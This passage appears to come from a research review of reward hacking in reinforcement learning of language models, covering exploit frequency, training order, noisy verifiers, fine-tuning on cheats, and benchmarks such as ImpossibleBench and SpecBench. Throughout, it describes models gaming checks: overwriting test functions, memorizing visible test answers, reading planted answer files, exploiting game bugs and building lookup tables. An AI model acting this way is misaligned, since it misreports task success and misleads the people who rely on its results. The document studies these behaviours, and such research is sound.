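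### Simulating the onset of hacking

Deng and colleagues tested the claim about initial frequency on a much larger scale. They ran GRPO 325 times on medium and hard LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and recorded more than 19 million outputs. In 305 runs, the loophole let the model write its own test function (Overwrite). In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program that passed only those still earned the full reward (Lazy).

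Policies that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset of hacking, and policies that rarely hacked sometimes reached it quickly. The definition of a hack may explain part of this. In Overwrite, an output counts as hacking if it weakens the tests, even when the attempt earns no reward or the program is correct. A high initial rate could therefore reflect mostly failed attempts, like those in Wu and Tang's first stage.

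In Lazy, Deng and colleagues counted an output as hacking only if it passed all the examples and none of the other tests. This rule picks out programs that memorize the example answers. At first, such programs were much rarer than genuine but wrong attempts that happened to pass the examples, yet they eventually dominated. Memorizing probably had the advantage because it works on almost any problem, while each wrong attempt works on only one.

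To predict the onset without running the full training, they built a simulator, SimHack. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an output is correct, hacking or other. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the three probabilities from samples of the base policy, 1,024 per problem for Overwrite and 256 for Lazy.
2. For the problems in the next training batch, draw outputs at random according to the current probabilities.
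3. Compute a GRPO-style advantage for each drawn output, and combine the advantages into an update.
4. Apply the update to every problem, including those outside the batch, and repeat.

The update acts on log-odds, the logarithms of the probabilities of correct and hacking outputs divided by the probability of other outputs. If Δ is the total change in a log-odds since the start of training, then at each step

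change in Δ = step size × (A × Δ + b)

The number A amplifies or dampens the change that training has already made, and b adds new change. Both depend on the advantages in the batch and on weights for how strongly each behavior on one problem affects each behavior on another, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on all the others. The full version also smooths the changes over successive steps. Deng and colleagues chose the weights that made the recorded outcomes of a few reference runs most probable.

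They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset for the larger one under eight training recipes, which differed in the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. Compared with real runs, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

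In this comparison, the medians of two sets of five identical runs differ by nearly a quarter because onset depends partly on chance. A difference of that size between single runs of two recipes therefore means little. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset and so counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack also needs reference runs on the same problems, so it can't predict hacking in an environment nobody has trained on.

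### The order of problems and the number of attempts

The training recipe changed the onset of hacking even when the base policy and the problems were the same. Training on easy problems first, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left together at the end, where correct attempts are rare and compete weakly with hacking.

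If so, the result supports the idea that rare targets are risky, but also shows that the average difficulty of a set of problems poorly predicts hacking. Wong and colleagues tested a different change, because they made the problems easier, whereas an easy-first order only rearranges them.

Reward hacking also began earlier with more attempts per problem. An exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 47% chance in 64. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, increasing the attempts from 16 to 64 makes the average update toward this exploit about 1.8 times as large for a problem with no correct attempts, but only about 3% larger for a problem that the model passes half the time.

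Extra attempts would help the model find a rare correct solution just as much as an exploit, so they should favor hacking mainly where the exploit is more common than the correct solution. A step with 64 attempts per problem also uses four times as many outputs as a step with 16, so hacking that starts in fewer steps doesn't necessarily start after fewer outputs.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the share of correct, honest programs before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Reordering the same problems can therefore delay hacking so much that researchers comparing hard and easy tasks could easily mistake the delay for an effect of difficulty.

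Their estimates of how often the base policy solves and hacks each problem would allow a more direct test of the hypothesis, using groups of problems that the base policy hacks equally often but solves at different rates. Each group would need its own training runs, because otherwise hacking learned on the hard problems would spread to the easy ones.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

A verifier can be wrong quite often without teaching a model to hack. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with corrupted rewards. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for a group of attempts at a problem with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. The average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the score from training with accurate rewards at flip rates up to 20%, and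 within about 2 points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40% and above. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true difference could be larger than 1 point.

Even this much error did little harm because it weakened the average update without changing its direction. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If A is the correct advantage and p is the probability that a group is flipped, the average advantage after corruption is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At a flip rate of 20%, the average update is 60% as strong as it would be without flips.

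Flipping the rewards of individual attempts lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 for accurate rewards, although only two runs used individual flips. The difference should be largest on hard problems. If all 16 attempts fail, flipping the whole group leaves every reward equal, so no update occurs. Flipping individual attempts at 10% creates 1.6 false passes on average, and the model learns from each one.

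Those false passes are still less dangerous than an exploit, because a different wrong output gets lucky each time. With random errors, as Gupta and Joshi write it,

average reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward

where f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output and m is the chance that it rejects a correct one. With f and m both at 10%, a correct program earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so over many groups training favors the correct one. An exploit that always passes earns 1 every time. Averaging over more groups can't expose it.

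Models can tolerate only so much random error, and the limit varies between them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model still learned well with 40% of problems flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors are unlikely to be random. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. This looks like overoptimization, but each judge had only one run, and the two curves came from different sets of problems.

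Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared both kinds of error on one task, adding and subtracting decimals. Their models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. Random errors mostly slowed learning. The researchers then made the verifier accept any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 0.6% with "python", 64.3% with "Certainly" and 85.6% with the accurate verifier. With "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the result. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly.

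Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of outputs that contain the trigger. They tested many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while common phrases with a positive one made accuracy level off too low. Rare phrases spread if their conditional advantage was positive and tended to die out if it was negative.

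Prime Intellect's claim that rarity only delays hacking is therefore too general. A rare exploit can disappear if it interferes with correct answers and the model produces enough correct answers for training to reinforce. On a task where the model almost never succeeded, the same phrases might have spread.

Many real errors in test suites give a model little that it can reuse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with either the original tests (about three per problem) or the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105) as the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems the two models differed by only 0.20 points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

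The share of false positives was as high in the first training steps as it was later. Nearly half of the false positives were wrong programs, and the base model had produced the same wrong outputs before training. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one problem is unlikely to pass the tests on another, but rewriting the test function works on every problem. This may be why training increased the use of loopholes in the LeetCode experiments but did not increase these errors, although larger models or longer training could give a different result.

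Zhang could also predict which problems would reward wrong programs by checking 16 outputs per problem from the base model before training. The correlation between predicted and actual false positives was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The quality of a problem's tests therefore affected these errors separately from its difficulty.

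## Fine-tuning experiments that change the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs. When developers do this before reinforcement learning, the examples change how often the model solves a problem and how often it cheats, while the problems, tests and loopholes stay the same. Researchers can then compare models fine-tuned on different examples to see whether a model's starting distances from solving and from cheating cause later hacking.

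### A few cheating examples before reinforcement learning

In *Countdown-Code*, a model must combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle, which a program can check exactly.

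The researchers first ran GRPO on eight models that they had not fine-tuned themselves. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then collected about 16,000 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that nobody had asked for. After fine-tuning on this set, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within about 100 steps. Neither had cheated without the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.

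The cheats in the examples caused this, rather than fine-tuning in general. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. If a model cheated in 1.2% of its attempts, the same rate as in the examples, the exploit would be 4.4 nats away, and the 256 attempts in each training step would include about three cheats for GRPO to reinforce. Without the cheating examples, the exploit was probably so rare that it seldom or never appeared during training.

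A nearby exploit wasn't always enough. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and almost never cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The examples may also have taught the model to cheat on hard puzzles, because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. In one published answer, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, then replaced the test with one that always passes, although the puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10. If the model learned to cheat after failed searches, it was most likely to cheat on the puzzles it found hardest to solve. Separate hacking rates for easy and hard puzzles would show whether this happened.

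The true reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B fell as cheating spread. Correct answers and cheats earned the same proxy reward, so ideal tilting would not have lowered the true reward, but the feedback that Moya and colleagues derived for ordinary gradient training could have.

### The share of cheats and the supply of correct examples

To vary the distance to the exploit, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. A model that reproduced those shares would start 3.0, 2.3 or 1.6 nats from the exploit. During reinforcement learning, all three models began hacking latest when fine-tuned on the set with 5% cheats.

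| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

This is good evidence that a closer exploit leads to earlier hacking, even though Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine the onset.

The total number of cheats seems to matter less than their share. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on nearly 200 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 cheats among 2,000. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer correct solutions, so the model may have been worse at the puzzles when reinforcement learning began. Hacking could therefore have increased because the exploit was closer to the starting model's behavior, because correct solutions were farther from it, or both.

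More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles without fine-tuning, but on only about 19% after fine-tuning on the set with 5% cheats. Cheating probably fell because that set also included 1,900 correct solutions. The hypothesis predicts this drop if those solutions brought the target closer.

Fine-tuning may also have made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's original exploit rarer. Without fine-tuning, all of the model's cheats changed the puzzle's target number. After fine-tuning, nearly all of them rewrote the test. Fine-tuning examples can evidently change which exploit a model uses as well as how often it cheats. To isolate the effect of the distance to the target, researchers would need to vary the number of correct examples while keeping the model's initial rate of each exploit fixed.

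### Giving models knowledge of hacks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) deliberately made hacks easier for models to reach. They gave the models knowledge of possible hacks, then trained them in production coding environments. *Countdown-Code* reports that these Claude models learned to hack and later misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging safety-related code. The experiment shows that models can learn to hack in realistic training when they already know what to try. Because the researchers supplied that knowledge, the experiment is weaker evidence about how often models would discover the hacks unaided.

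Developers can also describe a hack in the prompt, though the effect may be temporary. In *Countdown-Code*, models fine-tuned with prompts that described the loophole cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the description at test time, the cheating almost disappeared.

### Less hacking on harder coding problems

*Countdown-Code* also tested whether reward hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems. Each model was given up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5-nano then labeled programs as hacks if they copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The hacking rate is the share of programs labeled as hacks among those that passed the visible tests.

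| Model after reinforcement learning on the puzzles | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 4% and 3%, and Qwen3-8B was at 3% after fine-tuning. The puzzle exploit had usually been to rewrite the test, but the hacks on HumanEval took a new form. When asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, one model returned 1 for every input because both visible tests expected 1. Training on one exploit can therefore make a different exploit more likely on other tasks.

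All three models hacked less on LeetCode, which is harder. This result fits the hypothesis poorly. *Countdown-Code* attributes the difference to the exploit also being harder to carry out on LeetCode. That explanation is plausible for programs that return a fixed answer, because a single constant can't pass visible tests that expect different outputs. It is less convincing for programs that memorize the visible inputs and their answers, which should work about as well on either set of problems.

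Hacks must have been much rarer on LeetCode than on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, there were about 61 hacks for every 100 other passing programs on HumanEval, but only 16 on LeetCode. Other programs presumably pass less often on LeetCode, which is harder, so hacks per attempt must have fallen by more than this ratio suggests. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, which assumes that exploits are equally common.

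### Forgetting and KL divergence

Other fine-tuning experiments measure forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that forgetting increased with the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. The paper used KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the base model's outputs instead of the fine-tuned model's.

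In one controlled experiment, researchers trained a small network to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, using 500 images of each. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different policies could score 100%.

Suppose the base model gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance on an image of an even digit. A policy that gives each of the five even digits a 20% chance is always correct, with a KL(π ‖ π₀) of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is also always correct, but its KL is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

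Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. One version of supervised fine-tuning instead labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used two labels for each parity. The researchers trained about 500 models with each method, including checkpoints from partway through training. A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across the methods. Measures of change in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

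Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used correct labels calculated to keep the network closest to its starting point. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about the same forgetting as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that forgetting depends more on the final policy than on the algorithm that produced it.

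For language models, the fit was weaker, explaining 71% of the variation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty improved the new skills with little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting at similar scores on the new tasks.

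On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods, which train on the model's own current outputs, with two methods that train on fixed outside examples. The on-policy methods changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, and caused less forgetting, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

### Why on-policy training can stay close

For a pass-or-fail reward, Shenfeld and colleagues describe each round of reinforcement learning in two steps:

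1. Sample from the current policy and keep only the outputs that pass. Their distribution is the current policy conditioned on passing, which has the smallest KL from the current policy of any policy that always passes.
2. Adjust the network to match that distribution as closely as it can.

A theorem shows that repeating these steps leads to the always-passing policy closest to the base model if two conditions hold. The first is that the network matches the passing outputs almost exactly in each round. Ordinary gradient training, which takes only a small step each time, may not do this, and in Moya and colleagues' model it didn't end at the closest always-passing policy. The second condition restricts the set of policies that the network can represent, and real networks generally don't meet it.

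If the starting model rarely produces a behavior, even the closest policy that reliably produces it is far from that model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the KL needed to raise a success rate from the KL added by changes within the successful outputs or within the failures. In the digit example, the needed part of KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.69 nats, and always answering 0 adds 1.6 nats of avoidable KL. In the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, KL(π₀ ‖ π), reaching a 99% success rate takes at least 1.6 nats if the model starts at one in two, but 4.6 if it starts at one in a thousand. If their curve holds, a model should lose more of its earlier skill when it learns a rarer behavior, whichever method developers use.

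*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulation that represents old and new skills as separate peaks in a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning usually left the old peak intact but began to cause forgetting when the new target was farther from the starting policy.

### Later challenges to the forgetting results

With real models, Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but KL predicted forgetting less well. The correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a KL of about 71 and no loss on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, the same model had a KL of about 61 and lost 26 points on other tasks. They estimated KL from only 100 examples,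 but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise alone.

Two studies also found cases where the size of the change didn't predict forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had moved almost equally far by another measure of distribution change, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept more earlier skill after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, despite a larger KL. They measured KL on the earlier tasks instead of the new one, so their result doesn't directly test the rule in *RL's Razor*.

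In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question whether on-policy training is what protects earlier skills. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and found that lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the gain on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points on earlier tasks. They then tuned this method and an on-policy alternative for both new-task performance and retention. On science questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while the on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On legal questions, the on-policy method gained more and lost about half as much.

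*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) likewise found that when one model learns from another's predictions, the learning rate affects forgetting more than the source of the outputs does. These results cast more doubt on the importance of on-policy training than on that of KL, because gentler fine-tuning may also keep a model closer to its starting point.

Forgetting also seems to depend on how well the examples fit the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a Qwen model to fine-tune another Qwen model and a Gemma model. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma, which the paper attributes to the answers being less like Gemma's own.

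Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, choosing tasks with correct answers to which the starting model assigned relatively low probability. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after learning it, but 48.5% on the same tasks after training on all five. This fits the idea that models forget more when the training target is further from the starting model, though these tasks differ from those in earlier studies in many other ways.

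Penalizing KL on the new task doesn't reliably prevent losses on earlier tasks. It made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, and Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across model sizes. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports roughly the same losses in instruction following, mathematics and coding after fine-tuning on new documents, with or without a KL penalty. Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty applies to the wrong prompts. They prove that a small KL on the earlier tasks limits the loss on those tasks, but that a small KL on the new task limits it only when the tasks are similar.

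### Why forgetting and hacking are different harms

Forgetting and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Forgetting affects skills outside the new task and can occur even when the reward is perfect. In the digit experiment, every accepted answer was correct, so the network had no reward error to exploit. Hacking affects the task being trained and requires an error in the reward.

A training choice that reduces forgetting can increase reward hacking. In the hard coding problem, a model that always solves the problem has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, compared with 4.6 for one that always cheats. If forgetting depends on KL, the model that learns to cheat should keep more of its earlier skills. The always-passing policy closest to the base model cheats about ten times for every correct program, so a training method biased toward policies near the base model would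 reduce forgetting here but produce mostly cheats.

*RL's Razor* therefore supports the hypothesis only indirectly. It gives evidence that moving far from the base model, which rare targets require, causes forgetting. But how much a model hacks depends on where the exploit is relative to the base model, which these experiments don't vary.

Researchers could measure both cheating and the loss of unrelated skills in the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from *Countdown-Code*. One version cheats on nearly every puzzle, and the other solves most of them. If the cheating version has a smaller KL divergence from the base model and lost less on unrelated benchmarks, then staying close to the base model protected its other skills but did not prevent cheating.

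## Finished models given harder or impossible tasks

Researchers can test a finished model by giving it a task it will probably fail, leaving an exploit available and recording what it does. This measures how likely the model is to cheat when honest success is unlikely. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the test doesn't show how optimization would change that likelihood.

The tests are relevant to an assumption in much of the earlier arithmetic, that the chance of an exploit (q) stays fixed as the chance of a genuine success (p) falls. If models turn to exploits when honest attempts look hopeless, q rises as p falls, and training on hard tasks would start with a higher chance of exploits than that arithmetic assumes.

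### Planted exploits in three games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds a simulated file system to TextArena, a collection of text-based games for language models, and plants exploits there. In single-player games, one file contains the answer, and the agent can also read the game's source code, which contains a bug. In Wordle, for example, if a guess is too short, the program fills in the missing letters from the secret word. Because the exploits are known in advance, software can flag each use without a judge interpreting what the agent did.

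The researchers set five levels of difficulty in three games.

| Game | What varies | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves that shuffle the tiles | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Five models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-Codex, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each played ten games at every level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. In one Wordle game that allowed two guesses, a model read the source code, described the short-word bug as a cheat mechanism, planned to exploit it, and then opened a file containing the answer.

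With only ten games, a model that hacks in three could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the evidence comes from the same trend recurring across models and games. A flag also doesn't prove that a model intended to cheat. The prompt tells agents that they can use the file system and doesn't forbid opening particular files, so some may look out of curiosity. Curiosity alone wouldn't obviously increase with the number of disks, but accidents might. The bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and a model that loses track of seven disks could do this by mistake.

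The bug also saved more moves as the puzzle got harder. An honest solution takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. With the bug, 5 and 13 moves are enough, so cheating saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest. Wordle is a cleaner test in this respect, because the answer file contains the whole solution at every level.

### Exploits that are harder to find

A second experiment kept the game of Wordle the same and made the answer file harder to reach. At level 0, the prompt gave the file's location. At level 1, the file was in the home directory among decoys, and at levels 2 and 3 it was one and two directories deeper. Level 4 added more decoys, and level 5 encrypted the answer and put the key in a separate directory. Each model had 30 runs per level. The hack rate fell steadily for Claude, GPT and Gemini as the level rose. Qwen and Kimi hacked in every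 run at level 0 and in none at the other levels.

Allowing fewer guesses makes an honest win rarer without moving the answer file, and burying the file makes the exploit rarer without changing the game's difficulty. The two experiments therefore vary the distance to the target and the distance to the exploit separately, and the hack rate changed with both.

An invented example shows why the first response matters for training. Suppose an agent wins an easy game honestly 60% of the time and by cheating 5% of the time, so 92% of its wins are honest. On a hard game, it wins honestly 10% of the time. If it wins by cheating 5% of the time, as before, 67% of its wins are honest, but if that rate rises to 30%, 25% are. Further training on wins would start from that mixture of honest wins and cheating.

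Models that fail more often do not always hack more often. On the full benchmark of 21 games, Gemma 4 31B had the lowest win rate in games without hacks (39.6%) and hacked in only 9.0% of runs, while GLM-5.1 won 56.9% and hacked in 25.9%. Across all twelve models, win rate without hacks and hacking rate have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. Differences in earlier training probably matter more than how often a model fails.

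### Tasks with no honest solution

The limiting case is p = 0, where every pass is false. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this case by changing the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version has a single test that requires a wrong value, and the "conflicting" version has two tests that require different results for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and report any test that is wrong. The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

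GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Many models edited the tests. GPT-5 also used subtler methods, such as defining a value that counted as equal to any string, which satisfied two contradictory tests on one task.

Among the SWE-bench tasks, models cheated more when the original version of the task was easier. Honest success was impossible on all of these tasks, so the distance to the target didn't vary, and the result doesn't count against the hypothesis. The distance to the exploit probably did vary. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, an agent needs to understand several files even to cheat. On an easy task, the agent may also notice the contradiction sooner, because it quickly has a correct program and can see that one test still fails. *Countdown-Code* found a similar pattern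 on ordinary programming problems, with less hacking on the harder set. In the text games, by contrast, opening the answer file took the same effort at every level of difficulty.

Prompt wording had a much larger effect than difficulty is likely to have. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The change in wording increased the exploit's distance from 0.1 to 4.6 nats, although the tasks were equally impossible. Across the same range of prompts, the cheating rate of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from more than 85% to 33%.

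Many models also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. High cheating rates on impossible tasks may therefore be partly due to the lack of an acceptable way to give up.

Developers run similar tests before releasing a model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following hacking rates for that model and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

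| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every row. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models were already an exception. Because p is zero throughout, these rates measure how readily each model cheats when it can't succeed, but not how its behavior changes as success becomes less likely.

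### Coding projects and the number of steps

Real programming tasks are rarely impossible, but long ones may be too hard for an agent to do well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, for example with a database query that joins two tables, groups the results and filters them. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

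Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most projects. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. More steps did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. It changed less across steps under a strategy that refined a single chain of programs and kept the best one so far. The worst gaps persisted throughout the search and often widened.

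This kind of search optimizes the proxy, much as best-of-n does, even though no weights change. On the C compiler project, one run produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same run also produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected output for each visible test program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected this exploit because the project was hard enough that the genuine compiler scored much lower on the visible tests.

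Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A program like this earns reward through a weakness in the tests, like the false positives in repeated sampling, but the agent may not have been trying to exploit anything.

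The gap can also grow when behavior stays the same. Suppose every feature works on its own and each pair of features works together with probability 0.9. A hidden test that combines two features depends on one pair and passes 90% of the time. A test that combines five features depends on ten pairs and, if these fail independently, passes only 35% of the time. The gap rises from 10 points to 65 because the hidden tests are harder. The link between project size and the gap is therefore fairly weak evidence that agents hack more when honest success is rare.

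Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but richer visible tests increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks the signal, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

An earlier study, which they reprint in an appendix, measured the effect of the step budget on 43 tasks in speeding up GPU code. The proxy was the speed of the code in isolation, and the true measure was the speed of training a full model with it. The gap between success on the proxy and on the true measure grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The researchers think that most of the legitimate improvements came in early steps, so later steps produced gains that existed only in the proxy. But some of these gains may not involve an exploit. If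 a piece of code takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed reduces the total by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

### Shortcut answers to science questions

A model can also reach a correct answer without the reasoning a question is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking. It includes guessing a formula, searching numerically for an answer that fits, and recalling a plausible answer and checking it against only one of the conditions. A panel of language models judged each solution without seeing the reference answer. The table gives the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that the panel flagged. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard expert questions.

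| Problems | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All subjects | All subjects, strongest models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad and similar | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| HLE | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The first four columns overstate the effect of difficulty, because the harder sets include answers from weaker models, which took more shortcuts. The last column uses only the strongest current version of each model family, and the rate still rises from 2.2% to 26.3%.

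Measured against expert labels for 300 solutions to the harder problems, the panel of judges missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. If those error rates applied equally to both harder sets, the true shortcut rates would be about 26% for olympiad problems and 46% for HLE. The panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of sound solutions there. Judging errors may therefore explain part of the increase in the measured shortcut rate from textbook to olympiad problems.

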